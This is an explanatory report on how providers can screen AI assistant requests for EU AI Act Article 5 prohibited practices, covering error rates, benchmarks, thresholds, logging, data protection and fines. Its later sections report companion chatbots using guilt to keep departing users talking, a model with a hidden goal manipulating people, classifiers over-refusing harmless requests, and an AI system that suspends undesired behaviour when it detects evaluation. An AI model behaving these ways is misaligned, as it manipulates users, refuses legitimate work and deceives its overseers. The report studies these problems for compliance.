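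- **Recall** is the share of prohibited requests that the screen catches. A screen with a recall of 95% misses 5% of them.
- **False positive rate** is the share of harmless requests that the screen flags.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged requests that really are prohibited.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000,000 requests a month, and 100 of them ask for a prohibited practice. A first check that uses little compute has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. A more careful second check, applied only to the requests the first one flags, has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%. These figures are illustrative, and there seems to be no published base rate for Article 5.

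| | Prohibited requests | Harmless requests | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 999,900 | – |
| Flagged by the first check | 95 | about 5,000 | under 2% |
| Blocked after the second check | about 90 | about 100 | about 47% |

Nearly all the requests the first check flags are harmless. The second check clears most of them, so the screen wrongly refuses only one harmless request in 10,000, but more than half of the requests it refuses are still harmless.

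The same result follows from the odds that a flag is right:

odds after a check = odds before it × (recall / false positive rate)

The odds that a request is prohibited start at 1 to 9,999. The first check multiplies them by 190 (95% divided by 0.5%) and the second by 47.5, which gives odds of about 0.9 to 1, or a probability of 47%. If 1,000 requests were prohibited instead of 100, the same screen would have a precision of about 90%, and with 10 it would be about 8%.

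*HALLMARK* (2026) found the same effect in tools that look for made-up references in academic papers. If 2% of references were false, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right. The paper also notes that the base rate doesn't change the ranking of tools, which depends on the ratio of recall to false positive rate. A benchmark can therefore help a company choose a classifier, but it doesn't show what share of the classifier's refusals will be wrong.

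The calculation for the two checks is valid only if their errors are independent. They probably are not, because the harmless requests that reach the second check are the ones the first wrongly flagged, such as a compliance officer's questions about emotion recognition. If the second check wrongly blocked 20% of these instead of 2%, there would be about 1,000 wrong refusals a month, and precision would fall to about 8%.

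Dependence between the two checks can also mean that the screen misses fewer requests than the example suggests. If the first check catches mainly blatant requests, the second may recognise more than 95% of them. The company should therefore measure the second check on requests that the first has flagged.

### Why random audits do not find missed requests

A reviewer could find all the wrong refusals in the example by reading the 190 blocked requests. About five of the missed requests are among the nearly 995,000 that the first check let through. A random sample of 10,000 of these would contain 0.05 missed requests on average, so the company would need about 20 such samples to find one. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, reviewers would have to read about 450,000 requests.

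Running the second check on everything the first one passed would probably find most of the five, but at a 2% false positive rate it would also flag about 20,000 harmless requests.

The other five or so missed requests are easier to find. The first check flagged them, but the second cleared them along with about 4,900 harmless requests. Roughly one in 1,000 of these cleared requests is therefore a miss, a rate about 200 times that in the larger group.

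Reviewers can estimate the number of missed requests by sampling those that weren't blocked. They read a larger share of the requests that scored just below the blocking threshold, and a smaller share of those with very low scores. If they sample one in ten of the borderline requests and find two misses, they can estimate that the group contains about 20.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) gives some idea of how much this helps. Its classifier made errors in 17.2% of cases overall but in only 5.5% of the half where it was most confident, so about five in six errors were in the less confident half. Some of the sample should still come from requests with low scores, because reviewers who looked only at the less confident half would miss the remaining errors.

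### Seeded tests

A company can measure recall more directly by having its staff write prohibited requests, sending them to its live screen, and counting how many get through. For sexual images, much of this testing needs only written requests, so the company doesn't have to hold illegal material for it.

A screen that catches all 300 test requests it should block could still have a miss rate of about 1%. A screen with that miss rate would catch all 300 with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, zero misses in *n* tests rules out, with 95% confidence, only miss rates above roughly 3/*n*.

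If the 300 tests cover ten prohibitions equally, each prohibition gets 30, and a system that passes all 30 could still miss about 10% of the requests that violate that prohibition. The tests also need to differ in substance, because 300 rewordings of ten requests are little better than ten tests.

The same rule applies to random audits. If a sample of 10,000 contains no missed requests, there could still be about 300 among the 995,000, which is three times the total number of prohibited requests in the example.

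Seeded tests measure recall only on the kinds of request the testers thought of. Real users may phrase requests in ways nobody at the company would expect, so staff should add any real missed request they find to the tests.

### What published benchmarks test

Several public benchmarks come close to supplying the test requests a company needs, but none seems to test directly whether a screen can distinguish requests to carry out an Article 5 practice from similar harmless ones.

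**Benchmarks of over-refusal** contain harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse. XSTest, from 2023, has a few hundred questions that use alarming words innocently, and OR-Bench followed in 2024 with a much larger collection. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six current models on 5,914 harmless prompts from such benchmarks and found that the models have little room left to improve on the classic ones, which are now mainly of historical interest.

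*AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that process audio on requests that only appear harmful. Qwen3-Omni wrongly refused 48.8% of them and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4%. Refusals fell when the models also received a written description of the background. A screen for call recordings might likewise make fewer errors if it were given the recording's source.

Over-refusal benchmarks mostly test the main model. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared false alarms and misses for separate classifiers on general safety topics. ShieldGemma, with 9 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless items but missed 50.2% of harmful ones. General language models wrongly flagged 32.9% on average and missed 18.2%. WildGuard was more balanced, wrongly flagging 13.1% and missing 10.9%.

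**Multilingual benchmarks** have grown quickly, but most cover general harms. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) lists several, including XSafety (about 28,000 prompts in 10 languages) and M-ALERT (75,000 prompts in five European languages).

*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a multilingual test of Article 5. It uses language models to extract rules from AI laws and policies and to write requests that break or respect each rule. The Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish parts draw on the AI Act. The "plain" requests come in closely matched pairs. In the "disguised" set, the prohibited requests look like routine professional enquiries, and the harmless ones mention the banned practice for a legitimate purpose.

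| Classifier | Recall, plain | False positives, plain | Recall, disguised | False positives, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabelGuard-7B | 99% | 6% | 97% | 19% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 94% | 27% | 72% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 44% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 30% | 4% | 16% | 1% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the first two classifiers received the written rule, and they did far better than the others. This result supports giving a classifier specific rules but overstates how well a real screen would work. For each request, Zhao and colleagues supplied the one relevant rule, whereas a real screen has to work out which rule applies. They also developed BabelGuard themselves and trained it on requests generated from the same rules as the test.

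The figures in the table cover all 13 language settings, and Zhao and colleagues do not report separate results for prohibited practices. Only eight of the 45 rules in the Italian part are about prohibited practices, while others cover matters such as documentation and data quality. The English part uses an American risk framework and executive order instead of the AI Act.

Benchmarks based on the AI Act include *Poly-Guard*, which has 2,700 English requests in 27 risk categories, the first eight of which correspond to prohibited practices. On average across those eight, WildGuard flagged 92% of the violating requests and 94% of the harmless ones. The smaller version of IBM's Granite Guardian flagged 93% and 90%, so neither model distinguished the two groups.

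Two likely reasons are that the classifiers ran with default settings, without an Article 5 rule, and that the instructions for writing harmless requests suggested including words such as "fraud" and "extremist". Both models are also from 2025 or earlier.

*Poly-Guard* also labels some requests as violations even though they might not break Article 5. In one of its model examples, a technology chief wants help refining an algorithm that scores citizens. The assistant would be helping to design the tool but would not be scoring anyone itself. A company that blocks such requests as a precaution could use the example, but a company whose rules follow Article 5's legal conditions would have to relabel it.

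Other benchmarks of this kind test different abilities:

- *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) had a language model generate descriptions of AI systems from the text of Article 5 and other parts of the Act. The descriptions list facts such as the system's purpose and input data, which a chat message seldom provides.
- *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) asks 110 questions about the Act as it stood on 1 May 2026, before the Omnibus added the newest bans. A model could answer them all and still misjudge a manager's request.
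- *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) gives AI agents ordinary tasks and checks whether they break EU law in the process. Its 60 original requests cover six fields, including data protection and consumer protection, but not Article 5.

AIR-Bench, from 2024, was an early attempt to derive safety tests from government rules and company policies, and is now mainly history as well.

### Building an Article 5 test set

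A company that wants to test how its screen handles Article 5 will therefore need its own test set. Matched pairs are a good starting point. For each prohibited request, the company can write a permitted one that differs in a single deciding fact, such as whether a tool detects anger in the voices of staff or customers. It can count a pair as correct only if the classifier gets both requests right. A classifier that blocks everything would have perfect recall but score zero on pairs.

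The false positive rate will be much higher on near misses than on ordinary traffic, because the near misses are deliberately difficult. To estimate how many users it will wrongly refuse, the company needs a separate, much larger sample of ordinary requests. It can collect this sample by having the screen record its decisions without blocking anything, if data protection law allows.

Each language needs its own score, because a good average can hide a bad result in one language. *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that a classifier can do well in English and much worse elsewhere if its developers never tested the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests in other languages. Native speakers should write the test requests where possible, since translations often miss how people phrase things. Thirty prohibited requests for each of ten prohibitions in all 24 official EU languages would come to 7,200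 requests, so most companies will have to start with the languages their customers use most.

**Lawyers should label the requests**, because many labels depend on a legal condition. Legal experts likewise labeled the items in *AIReg-Bench* (2025), which tests how well language models assess compliance with AI regulation.

For a request screen, each lawyer could work alone and decide whether the request asks for something Article 5 bans and, separately, whether the company's own rules block it. Separate answers matter when a company deliberately blocks more than the law requires. Worked examples also help. In the experiments for *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), people who had to classify AI systems under the Act used examples that gave the correct classification and the reasons for it more than any other form of support.

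If lawyers disagree on a label because one of them has overlooked something, a short discussion should settle it. If they disagree because the request leaves out a fact, the correct label may be "review", and the company can add two versions of the request that supply the fact in different ways.

Sometimes the lawyers will disagree because the law is unsettled, as with inferring employees' emotions from written messages. Labeling these requests by majority vote would hide that uncertainty, so the company should keep them in a separate group, decide how the screen should treat them for now, and report their results separately. It can then relabel the whole group if a court or the Commission settles the question.

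Removing every disputed request would make the test too easy. Zhao and colleagues had five language models label each item and kept it only if at least four agreed. This makes the labels more consistent but leaves out many of the cases that are hardest to screen. Even on the remaining items, individual human annotators, who were not required to have legal expertise, agreed with the label only 81.6% of the time.

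Wrong labels also distort the results. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that one English benchmark labels many harmless items as harmful, which makes classifiers appear to miss more harmful items than they do. Staff should therefore check the label whenever the classifier disagrees with it. They should also recheck some items where the two agree, because correcting only the apparent errors would inflate the score.

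### Setting the threshold

Lowering the threshold for blocking catches more prohibited requests but also wrongly refuses more harmless ones. Many papers report only F1, which reflects a single threshold and can hide large differences between classifiers. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that, at a false positive rate of 1%, a small model that gives its verdict in a single step caught 44.8% of harmful items, while one that reasons first caught 10.1%. Even a 1% rate would mean about 10,000 wrong flags a month in the example, which might be acceptable for a first check but not for refusals.

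The company needs a score before it can set a threshold, but a language model may return only a word such as "unsafe". For a score, *TWGuard* (2026) uses the probability that the model assigned to the first token of its verdict. But *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* found that its reasoning model's scores were almost all close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold had little effect.

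If the score is a reliable probability *p* that a request is prohibited, the company can set the threshold by comparing the harm of the two errors. On average, blocking the request costs (1 − *p*) times the harm of a wrong refusal, and passing it costs *p* times the harm of a missed request. Blocking is better when:

*p* > harm of a wrong refusal / (harm of a wrong refusal + harm of a missed request)

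A company that considers a missed request nine times as harmful as a wrong refusal should block any request with more than a 10% probability of being prohibited. The threshold can differ between prohibitions. For intimate images, the company might choose a ratio of 99 to 1, which lowers the threshold to 1%.

However, scores are often misleading as probabilities. Suppose half the requests in a test set are prohibited and the classifier's scores are accurate on that set. If only one real request in 10,000 is prohibited, a real request that scores 0.99 has about a 1% chance of being prohibited. The company can correct for this if it knows the base rate, but it usually has only a rough guess.

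A more practical method is to set a limit on wrong refusals, say one in 10,000 requests, and use ordinary traffic to find the lowest threshold that stays within it. The test set then shows how many prohibited requests the screen would miss at that threshold. If it misses too many, the company needs a better classifier or must accept more wrong refusals.

The law does not set a target. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major framework for regulating AI defines acceptable risk in measurable terms, so the company has to choose its own limits and be able to explain them. It should also keep part of the test set unused until it has fixed the threshold, because a threshold adjusted to fit particular requests will perform better on those requests than on new ones.

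## Prohibited practices that a request screen cannot detect

An assistant can manipulate a user whose requests are harmless. In one of the European Commission's examples, a chatbot exploits migrants' discontent and answers their questions in ways that push them towards extremist views. In another, a therapeutic chatbot takes advantage of users with mental disabilities to get them to buy expensive medical products. Points (a) and (b) of Article 5(1) are meant to stop such conduct, but a request screen would not detect it because the manipulation occurs in the chatbot's replies.

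Other bans can escape a screen too, when the purpose emerges only over many messages or in what an agent or employer does afterwards.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

The most direct evidence of manipulation comes from companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six of them respond when a user wants to leave. A language model played the user for four exchanges, and the researchers then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." They collected 200 replies per app. Of the 1,000 replies from five of the apps, 374 used guilt, pressure or a similar tactic to keep the user talking. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a well-being app called Flourish, gave no such replies, so companion apps can evidently work without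 these tactics.

The researchers then tried the tactics on 1,161 people, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Example | Average messages sent afterwards | Average time spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | "Goodbye and take care." | 0.2 | 16 seconds |
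| Hint that the user will miss something | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.6 | 98 seconds |
| Refusal to let the user go | "No, you're not going." | 1.6 | 63 seconds |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.5 | 55 seconds |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 seconds |
| Claim to need the user | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.9 | 42 seconds |

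The hint kept people in the conversation by making them curious, and anger accounted for some of the extra messages under every tactic. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, about three-quarters of the users repeated that they were leaving.

In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges. The claim to need the user and the refusal to let go made them more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. The hint had no significant effect on either, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A provider that relies on complaints may therefore overlook the hint, which is the most effective of these tactics.

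### Which legal conditions the evidence supports

These experiments are good evidence that the apps use manipulative techniques and that the techniques change what people do. The researchers assigned the replies at random, so the wording caused the longer stays. It is less clear that the replies "appreciably" impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. Even the hint kept people only 82 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye did, and a prominent button let them end the conversation.

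The main missing condition is significant harm, which De Freitas and colleagues did not measure. The tactics are better described as "manipulative" than "subliminal" because users could read every message, though the researchers say the tactics align with the AI Act's wording on subliminal techniques.

Two of the European Commission's examples suggest where the boundary lies. A companion app may break the ban if it makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour that could lead to harm such as suicide. An app is outside the ban if its human-like design only makes it more engaging and is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. One clingy goodbye is closer to the second example, but the same goodbye sent every night for a year to someone with few other contacts could be closer to the first.

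*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes how such dependency can develop. Some chatbots act as if they had a stake in the relationship, for example by mentioning "the love that we shared". This encourages users to rely on them emotionally, which keeps users in the app and deepens the reliance. Such reliance is closer to the harm Article 5 requires than a delayed goodbye is, but an authority would still need to show that a particular system is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

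The European Commission warns about human-like systems that foster unhealthy attachment in children. But De Freitas and colleagues leave adolescents to future research, so their results provide little evidence about young users, whom the law protects most.

### Manipulation by general-purpose assistants

An assistant can also manipulate people on behalf of whoever wrote its system prompt. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. About two-thirds of them discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. The rest read information cards that also favoured one side.

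In one version, the system prompt instructed the model to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. In the other, it gave the model the hidden goal but instructed it not to deceive anyone. In the policy discussions, 30.3% of replies in the first version and 8.8% in the second contained a manipulative cue. Both versions changed people's beliefs more often than the cards did, and the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. The number of manipulative cues in a model's replies is therefore a poor measure of its influence.

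The study did not include a model without a hidden goal, so it does not show how often an ordinary assistant uses such cues. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites DarkBench, a benchmark in which about half of conversations across 14 models contained manipulative patterns. However, these patterns include flattery and attempts to retain users, many of which would be too minor to fall under Article 5.

Akbulut and colleagues kept the possible harm below the Act's threshold because causing participants significant harm would be unethical. Any provider that tests its assistant on people faces the same limit. The provider can measure techniques and their effects on behaviour, but it needs other evidence, such as incident reports or medical research, to judge whether significant harm is likely.

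### Controls on the assistant's conduct

**Product review before launch** is the best time to look for manipulation, because the company can still change the design. Reviewers could repeat the farewell test with a few hundred goodbyes. They could also test other situations where the company's interests conflict with the user's, such as when a user cancels a subscription or asks whether a cheaper product would do.

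The review should cover more than the assistant's replies, because a check on messages would miss a payment screen that appears in the middle of an emotional conversation. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which are designs that exploit people's urge to maintain relationships. It reports that companion platforms are finding ways to charge for continued contact, such as limits on dialogue.

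Reviewers also need to ask whose interests a nudge serves. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026) notes that a motivational chatbot with a clear medical purpose can more plausibly be said to act in the patient's interest, while one that steers patients towards particular brands may raise problems under consumer law.

A short review can miss dependency that takes months to develop. An AI system may also behave differently under test. The European Commission gives the example of one that learns to recognise an evaluation and suspends its undesired behaviour until the evaluation is over.

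**System-prompt and design rules** can remove some causes of manipulation. A companion chatbot's prompt could require it to answer a goodbye with a goodbye, and the company could stop using session length as a measure of success. A provider that lets business customers write system prompts should check those prompts for hidden goals, which the end user's messages will not reveal. Such rules do not always work. Gemini still used manipulative cues in 8.8% of replies after the researchers had told it not to deceive. A rule may also conflict with what the model learned in training.

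**Output checks** examine each reply before the user sees it. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to look for eight manipulative cues, and a provider could run a similar check on live replies. It would catch a blatant threat or appeal to guilt. It would have more trouble with "I want to say one more thing", which is manipulative mainly because the user has just said goodbye, so the check needs the preceding messages as input. It could also wrongly flag an appeal to fear that the user needs to hear, such as a warning about a dangerous dose of medicine. Akbulut and colleagues validated their check only on policy discussions, so a provider would have to validate it again for conversations about health or companionship.

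The company must also decide what to do with a flagged reply. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface that marks manipulative messages and explains the tactic. But *AI Watchdog* notes that people who recognise manipulation still report being influenced by it. If a reply could cause serious harm, withholding it or having the model rewrite it is safer than showing it with a warning.

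### Intent that no single message shows

A landlord might ask an assistant to list late payments in January, summarise neighbours' complaints in February, and suggest which leases to renew in March. Each request is routine, but together they could amount to social scoring. **Conversation-level review**, in which a person or a classifier looks at a longer stretch of the exchange, could detect this pattern. It could also reveal that a companion chatbot keeps drawing the same user back into conversation.

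A request screen works less well when several people share the task. In a housing association, one employee may collect the complaints, another may produce the ratings, and a third may decide on the leases, all from separate accounts and without trying to hide anything. Other users will try to evade the screen. A provider could look for patterns across a customer's accounts, but because the European Commission has warned against general monitoring, a review is easier to justify after a report or repeated blocks. The housing association is better placed than the provider to notice what its employees are doing.

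When an AI agent carries out a request, the prohibited practice may appear only in its tool calls. Suppose a letting agency tells an AI agent to "deal with the applications for the flat on Mill Street". The agent searches for each applicant on social media, rates their reliability and rejects those with low ratings. A request screen would find nothing to block in the instruction. **Limits on tools and data** are useful here because they don't require interpreting anyone's intent. The agency can withhold web search from the agent and require a person to approve each rejection. These limits cannot prevent the misuse of data that the agent needs for its work, and a person who approves every rejection without reading it adds little protection.

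An output can be lawful when the assistant produces it but later be used in a prohibited way. A call centre might use emotion recognition only for permitted training. If a supervisor copies the results into an appraisal six months later, no check on the original request or reply could have caught this. The employer can restrict access to the results and explain in staff training why they must stay out of appraisals, which prevents honest mistakes but not deliberate misuse. The provider can forbid such use in its contract terms, which don't detect breaches but give it grounds to act if it learns of one.

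Contract terms and training also help when a deciding fact is outside the chat, such as whether police already have evidence against a suspect. The provider can require the customer to establish that fact before using the feature and to name someone responsible for doing so. The provider will still have difficulty detecting a false answer.

### An HR assistant connected to video meetings

Suppose an employer connects an AI assistant for HR to its video-meeting tool. The tool has an optional feature that analyses faces and voices and scores how bored or annoyed each participant seems. An HR officer asks the assistant to "prepare notes for Thursday's appraisals". The request does not mention emotions, so the request screen passes it. The assistant retrieves the scores and writes that one employee has seemed resentful since March.

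By then, the tool has already made the banned inferences. If 30 employees each attend four meetings a week, it makes 120 assessments a week without anyone typing a request. If the HR officer asks two direct questions about people's moods, even a perfect request screen would block only those two questions. Switching off the feature stops all 120 assessments and leaves the assistant with no new scores to retrieve.

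Showing only group results would probably not exempt a system from the ban in Article 5(1)(f). TechRadar's *New Zoom tool will warn you if you’re boring everyone* describes an add-on that measures sentiment from each participant's feed but displays only an aggregate. Any participant can disable it by typing "opt out". The add-on must still analyse individuals to produce the aggregate, and the ban makes no exception for people who do not object. The European Commission says the ban covers systems that infer a hybrid team's emotional tone from voices and images in video calls, even though such systems typically aim to prevent conflict.

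The trade association AVIXA advises auditing meeting-room systems feature by feature, because a product's legal status depends on what it does, not its label. AVIXA's list of features to remove includes sentiment analytics in general, which is the cautious choice for software that analyses only text.

Microsoft's restriction on Copilot in Teams, by contrast, only blocks questions. According to Office 365 IT Pros, the original setting applied only to users in a group the administrator had chosen, so anyone outside it could still ask. Switching off a feature that analyses faces does not depend on who asks or how they phrase the question.

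The employer should also check what else the assistant can access. If the main model accepts audio or video, it could infer emotions from the recordings itself, so the employer should give it only transcripts and block access to old scores. If the assistant does not need transcripts, the employer can withhold those too. Microsoft has announced a control that lets Teams administrators decide whether apps and agents can read transcripts.

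Even if the assistant receives only transcripts, it could still write that someone "sounds bitter". An output check could remove such remarks if the employer doesn't allow them. None of these settings would stop a manager from downloading a recording and uploading it to a different assistant, so the employer also needs to restrict downloads and tell managers why the feature is off.

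## Records, data protection and enforcement

An employer that switches off emotion analysis in its meeting tool may have to prove it did so if an employee complains a year later. A provider may have to explain why its screening allowed one request and blocked another. The AI Act gives them little guidance on which records to keep, because its logging duties concern high-risk systems and Article 5 contains none. Each company therefore has to choose its own records, within the limits of data protection law.

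### What a company should be able to show

An authority will probably want to know how the screen worked on a particular date and who had decided that it should work that way. A company can answer if it keeps:

- every version of the screening rules, with its dates, its legal source and the name of the manager who approved it
- the test results for each version, by prohibition and language, including the failures
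- the thresholds, the reasons for them and any limits the company set on wrong refusals
- incidents and corrections, with dates

A dated record of how a provider responds to reported misuse would help it show that it corrects such misuse, as the two newest bans require. For example, the record might cover a case in which a user reports on a Monday that an image editor has undressed a colleague in a photograph. An engineer finds that a software update had bypassed the request screen, and the product manager switches the editor off that afternoon. On Wednesday the team restores the screen and adds 40 similar requests to its tests, and the manager approves the relaunch.

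Most of these records need no personal data, so the company can keep them for years. Five years is a sensible minimum, because the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises some AI systems, generally has that long to impose a fine. In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, the period starts on the day of the infringement or, if it continues, on the day it ends.

Records can also count against a company. If a test in March showed that the screen missed a third of prohibited requests in Polish, and nobody acted until September, the records prove that the company knew about the problem during those months.

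### A sample log entry

Individual requests need a separate log that is kept for a much shorter time. The entry below records the request from the manager who uploaded a team call and asked who resented the new rota.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 48213 | Connects the entry to a request for review |
| Time | 3 December 2026, 14:12 | Shows which rules were in force |
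| Account | Code 7F3A (staff keep the key elsewhere) | Lets authorised staff find the user's entries |
| Product | Assistant for businesses | Explains which default applied |
| Rule | EM-2, version 7 | Leads to the exact wording and its approver |
| Classifier | Version 3.1 | Lets engineers repeat the test |
| Facts used | Video attached; message refers to "our team" | Shows why the classifier assumed the people were staff |
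| Score and threshold | 0.93; block at 0.80 | Shows how close the decision was |
| Action | Blocked before the main model; English template, version 4 | Shows what the user saw |
| Review | None requested | Records any human decision |
| Deletion date | 3 March 2027 | Enforces the retention limit |

The entry leaves out the video, the full message and the manager's name. But without the message, nobody can check later whether the block was correct. The company could store the text of blocked requests separately until a reviewer has read it, which might take a few days for the 190 blocks a month in the earlier example. It could then delete the text unless the user has contested the block.

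The company needs only a daily count of the million or so requests that pass the screen each month, plus a sample that reviewers can check for requests the screen missed. It can keep monthly totals for each rule after the individual entries expire.

### What data protection law allows

Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in force, so logs kept to comply with Article 5 must also comply with the GDPR. The GDPR still applies if the logs replace names with codes, as long as someone can link the codes back to the names.

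The company first needs **a legal basis** for the log. Consent is a poor choice, especially at work, where employees may feel unable to refuse. A legal obligation is also a weak basis under the older bans, because Article 5 does not require anyone to screen requests. It is a stronger basis for image tools, whose providers need safeguards, but the law does not specify a log even there. Most companies would have to rely on their legitimate interests and show that the log is necessary and that the interests of the people in it do not outweigh their own.

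The company cannot rely on legitimate interests alone to process special categories of data, which include health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. A user who uploads a photograph and asks which people in it are gay has sent the company sensitive data about people who may never have used the service. The GDPR forbids processing such data unless an exception applies, and the exceptions are hard to apply here. The company cannot ask strangers in a photograph for explicit consent, and the exception for substantial public interest needs a basis in EU or national law. The exception for legal claims might cover a disputed block, but hardly every blocked request.

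Even an automatic check processes the data for a moment, so storing nothing reduces this difficulty but does not remove it.

The label in the log can be sensitive too. "Child sexual abuse material: blocked" beside an account code suggests someone attempted a crime. The GDPR lets private companies process data about criminal offences only if EU or national law authorises it. Lawyers could dispute whether a classifier's flag counts as such data, but the company should at least restrict access to these entries. If a user uploads an illegal image, keeping a copy may itself be a crime, so staff need a procedure, approved in advance by a lawyer, for reporting and removing it.

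**Retention** is harder to settle because the GDPR and the AI Act can conflict. The GDPR requires a company to delete personal data it no longer needs, and the chance that an authority might ask for it does not justify keeping everything for five years. Under Article 75a of the AI Act, however, the AI Office can order a company to retain all data and documents the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance. The company's software should therefore delete entries automatically but let a named person suspend deletion when such an order arrives.

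A company should also tell users that the screen exists and what it records. Checking every message is likely to be high-risk processing under the GDPR, so the company should carry out a data protection impact assessment before switching the screen on.

### When the log becomes a profile

An employer that pays for an assistant may ask the provider for a list of staff whose requests the screen blocked. In the earlier example, about 100 of the 190 blocked requests were harmless, so the list would contain more wrong refusals than real attempts. It might include the compliance officer checking a supplier's software and the union official who wanted to know whether the company was monitoring staff. If employees learn they are on it, they may stop asking whether a practice is legal.

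The provider can give the employer monthly counts for each rule instead. These are usually enough to show that a department needs training. If the employer needs to identify a user, a human reviewer should first read the request and confirm that it broke the rule. National law may set further limits, and in some countries the employer must also involve the works council.

Combining the entries creates a bigger problem. If an AI system turned each user's blocked requests over a year into a trust score, using that score could itself breach the ban on social scoring. A provider that suspends someone's access to an image editor after repeated attempts to undress colleagues in photos is probably within the law, because the penalty is related and proportionate to the behaviour. An employer that used the score to decide on promotions would be much closer to a breach.

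A provider should be equally careful about predicting which users will commit crimes. The ban on crime prediction would not apply to most providers, but it might apply to one that ranked its users for the police.

### Fines and what reduces them

Under Article 99, the maximum fine for breaching Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% figure is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets, the maximum is whichever of the two is lower.

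The Omnibus extended the lower maximum to "small mid-caps", the next size up, but only for other infringements. A growing company can therefore face a sudden jump:

| Company | Annual turnover | 7% of turnover | Maximum fine under Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small enterprise | €10 million | €0.7 million | €0.7 million |
| Small mid-cap | €100 million | €7 million | €35 million |
| Large company | €2 billion | €140 million | €140 million |

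Actual fines may be far lower, and an authority may decide not to impose one. When deciding whether to fine a company and how much, the authority considers, among other things, how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, whether the company profited and whether it acted intentionally or negligently. The authority also takes into account any fines that other authorities have imposed for the same conduct, for example under the GDPR.

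Preparation can help a company on several of the factors that authorities consider, including its "technical and organisational measures", its cooperation, its efforts to limit the harm and whether it reported the infringement itself. A screen with a date on each rule and honest test results is evidence of those technical and organisational measures. But it is not a complete defence under the eight older bans. For example, an employer that inferred its staff's emotions has still broken the law, even if it had a good screen that missed the request.

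Supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to an authority's request carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. A company that handed over its English test results but left out the bad Polish ones would risk this fine.

Public bodies may avoid fines altogether, because each member state decides to what extent they can be fined. A city could therefore be fined for running a banned social scoring scheme, while a city in another country that did the same is only ordered to stop.

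### National authorities and the AI Office

Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office has exclusive competence over a provider if the same company or group developed both the AI system and its underlying model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act. National market surveillance authorities supervise most other providers.

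| System | Who supervises the provider | Who supervises an employer that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant built on the provider's own model | AI Office | National authority |
| A chatbot built on another company's model | National authority | National authority |
| An assistant inside a designated platform | AI Office | National authority |

The first situation has exceptions, including systems provided by the police and some provided by financial institutions. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees EU institutions and can fine them up to €1.5 million for breaching Article 5.

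Article 75 gives the AI Office a much bigger role for the largest assistants than Köver describes. Köver presents national authorities as the enforcers of Article 5 and the AI Office as a coordinator. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, so OpenAI comes under the AI Office on both grounds.

A single incident can involve two authorities. If a manager uses such an assistant to rank staff by mood, the national authority deals with the employer and the AI Office with the provider. A national authority that suspects the provider can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office must say within four months whether it will act.

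The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and order explanations of how it works. It can also accept binding commitments from a company instead of pursuing the case. A company that ignores certain orders risks periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

### How to complain

The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* lets individuals and organisations report systems within the AI Office's exclusive competence. They can write in any official EU language, but they must give their name, the country and a detailed description. The AI Office may pass a complaint to a national authority if the complainant agrees.

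An employee whose boss misused an assistant would normally need to go to the national authority instead. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* (2026) reports that advertisers likewise remain under national supervision when they use a platform's AI tools. People who work with a provider can use a separate whistleblower tool and stay anonymous while answering follow-up questions.

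### Enforcement up to December 2026

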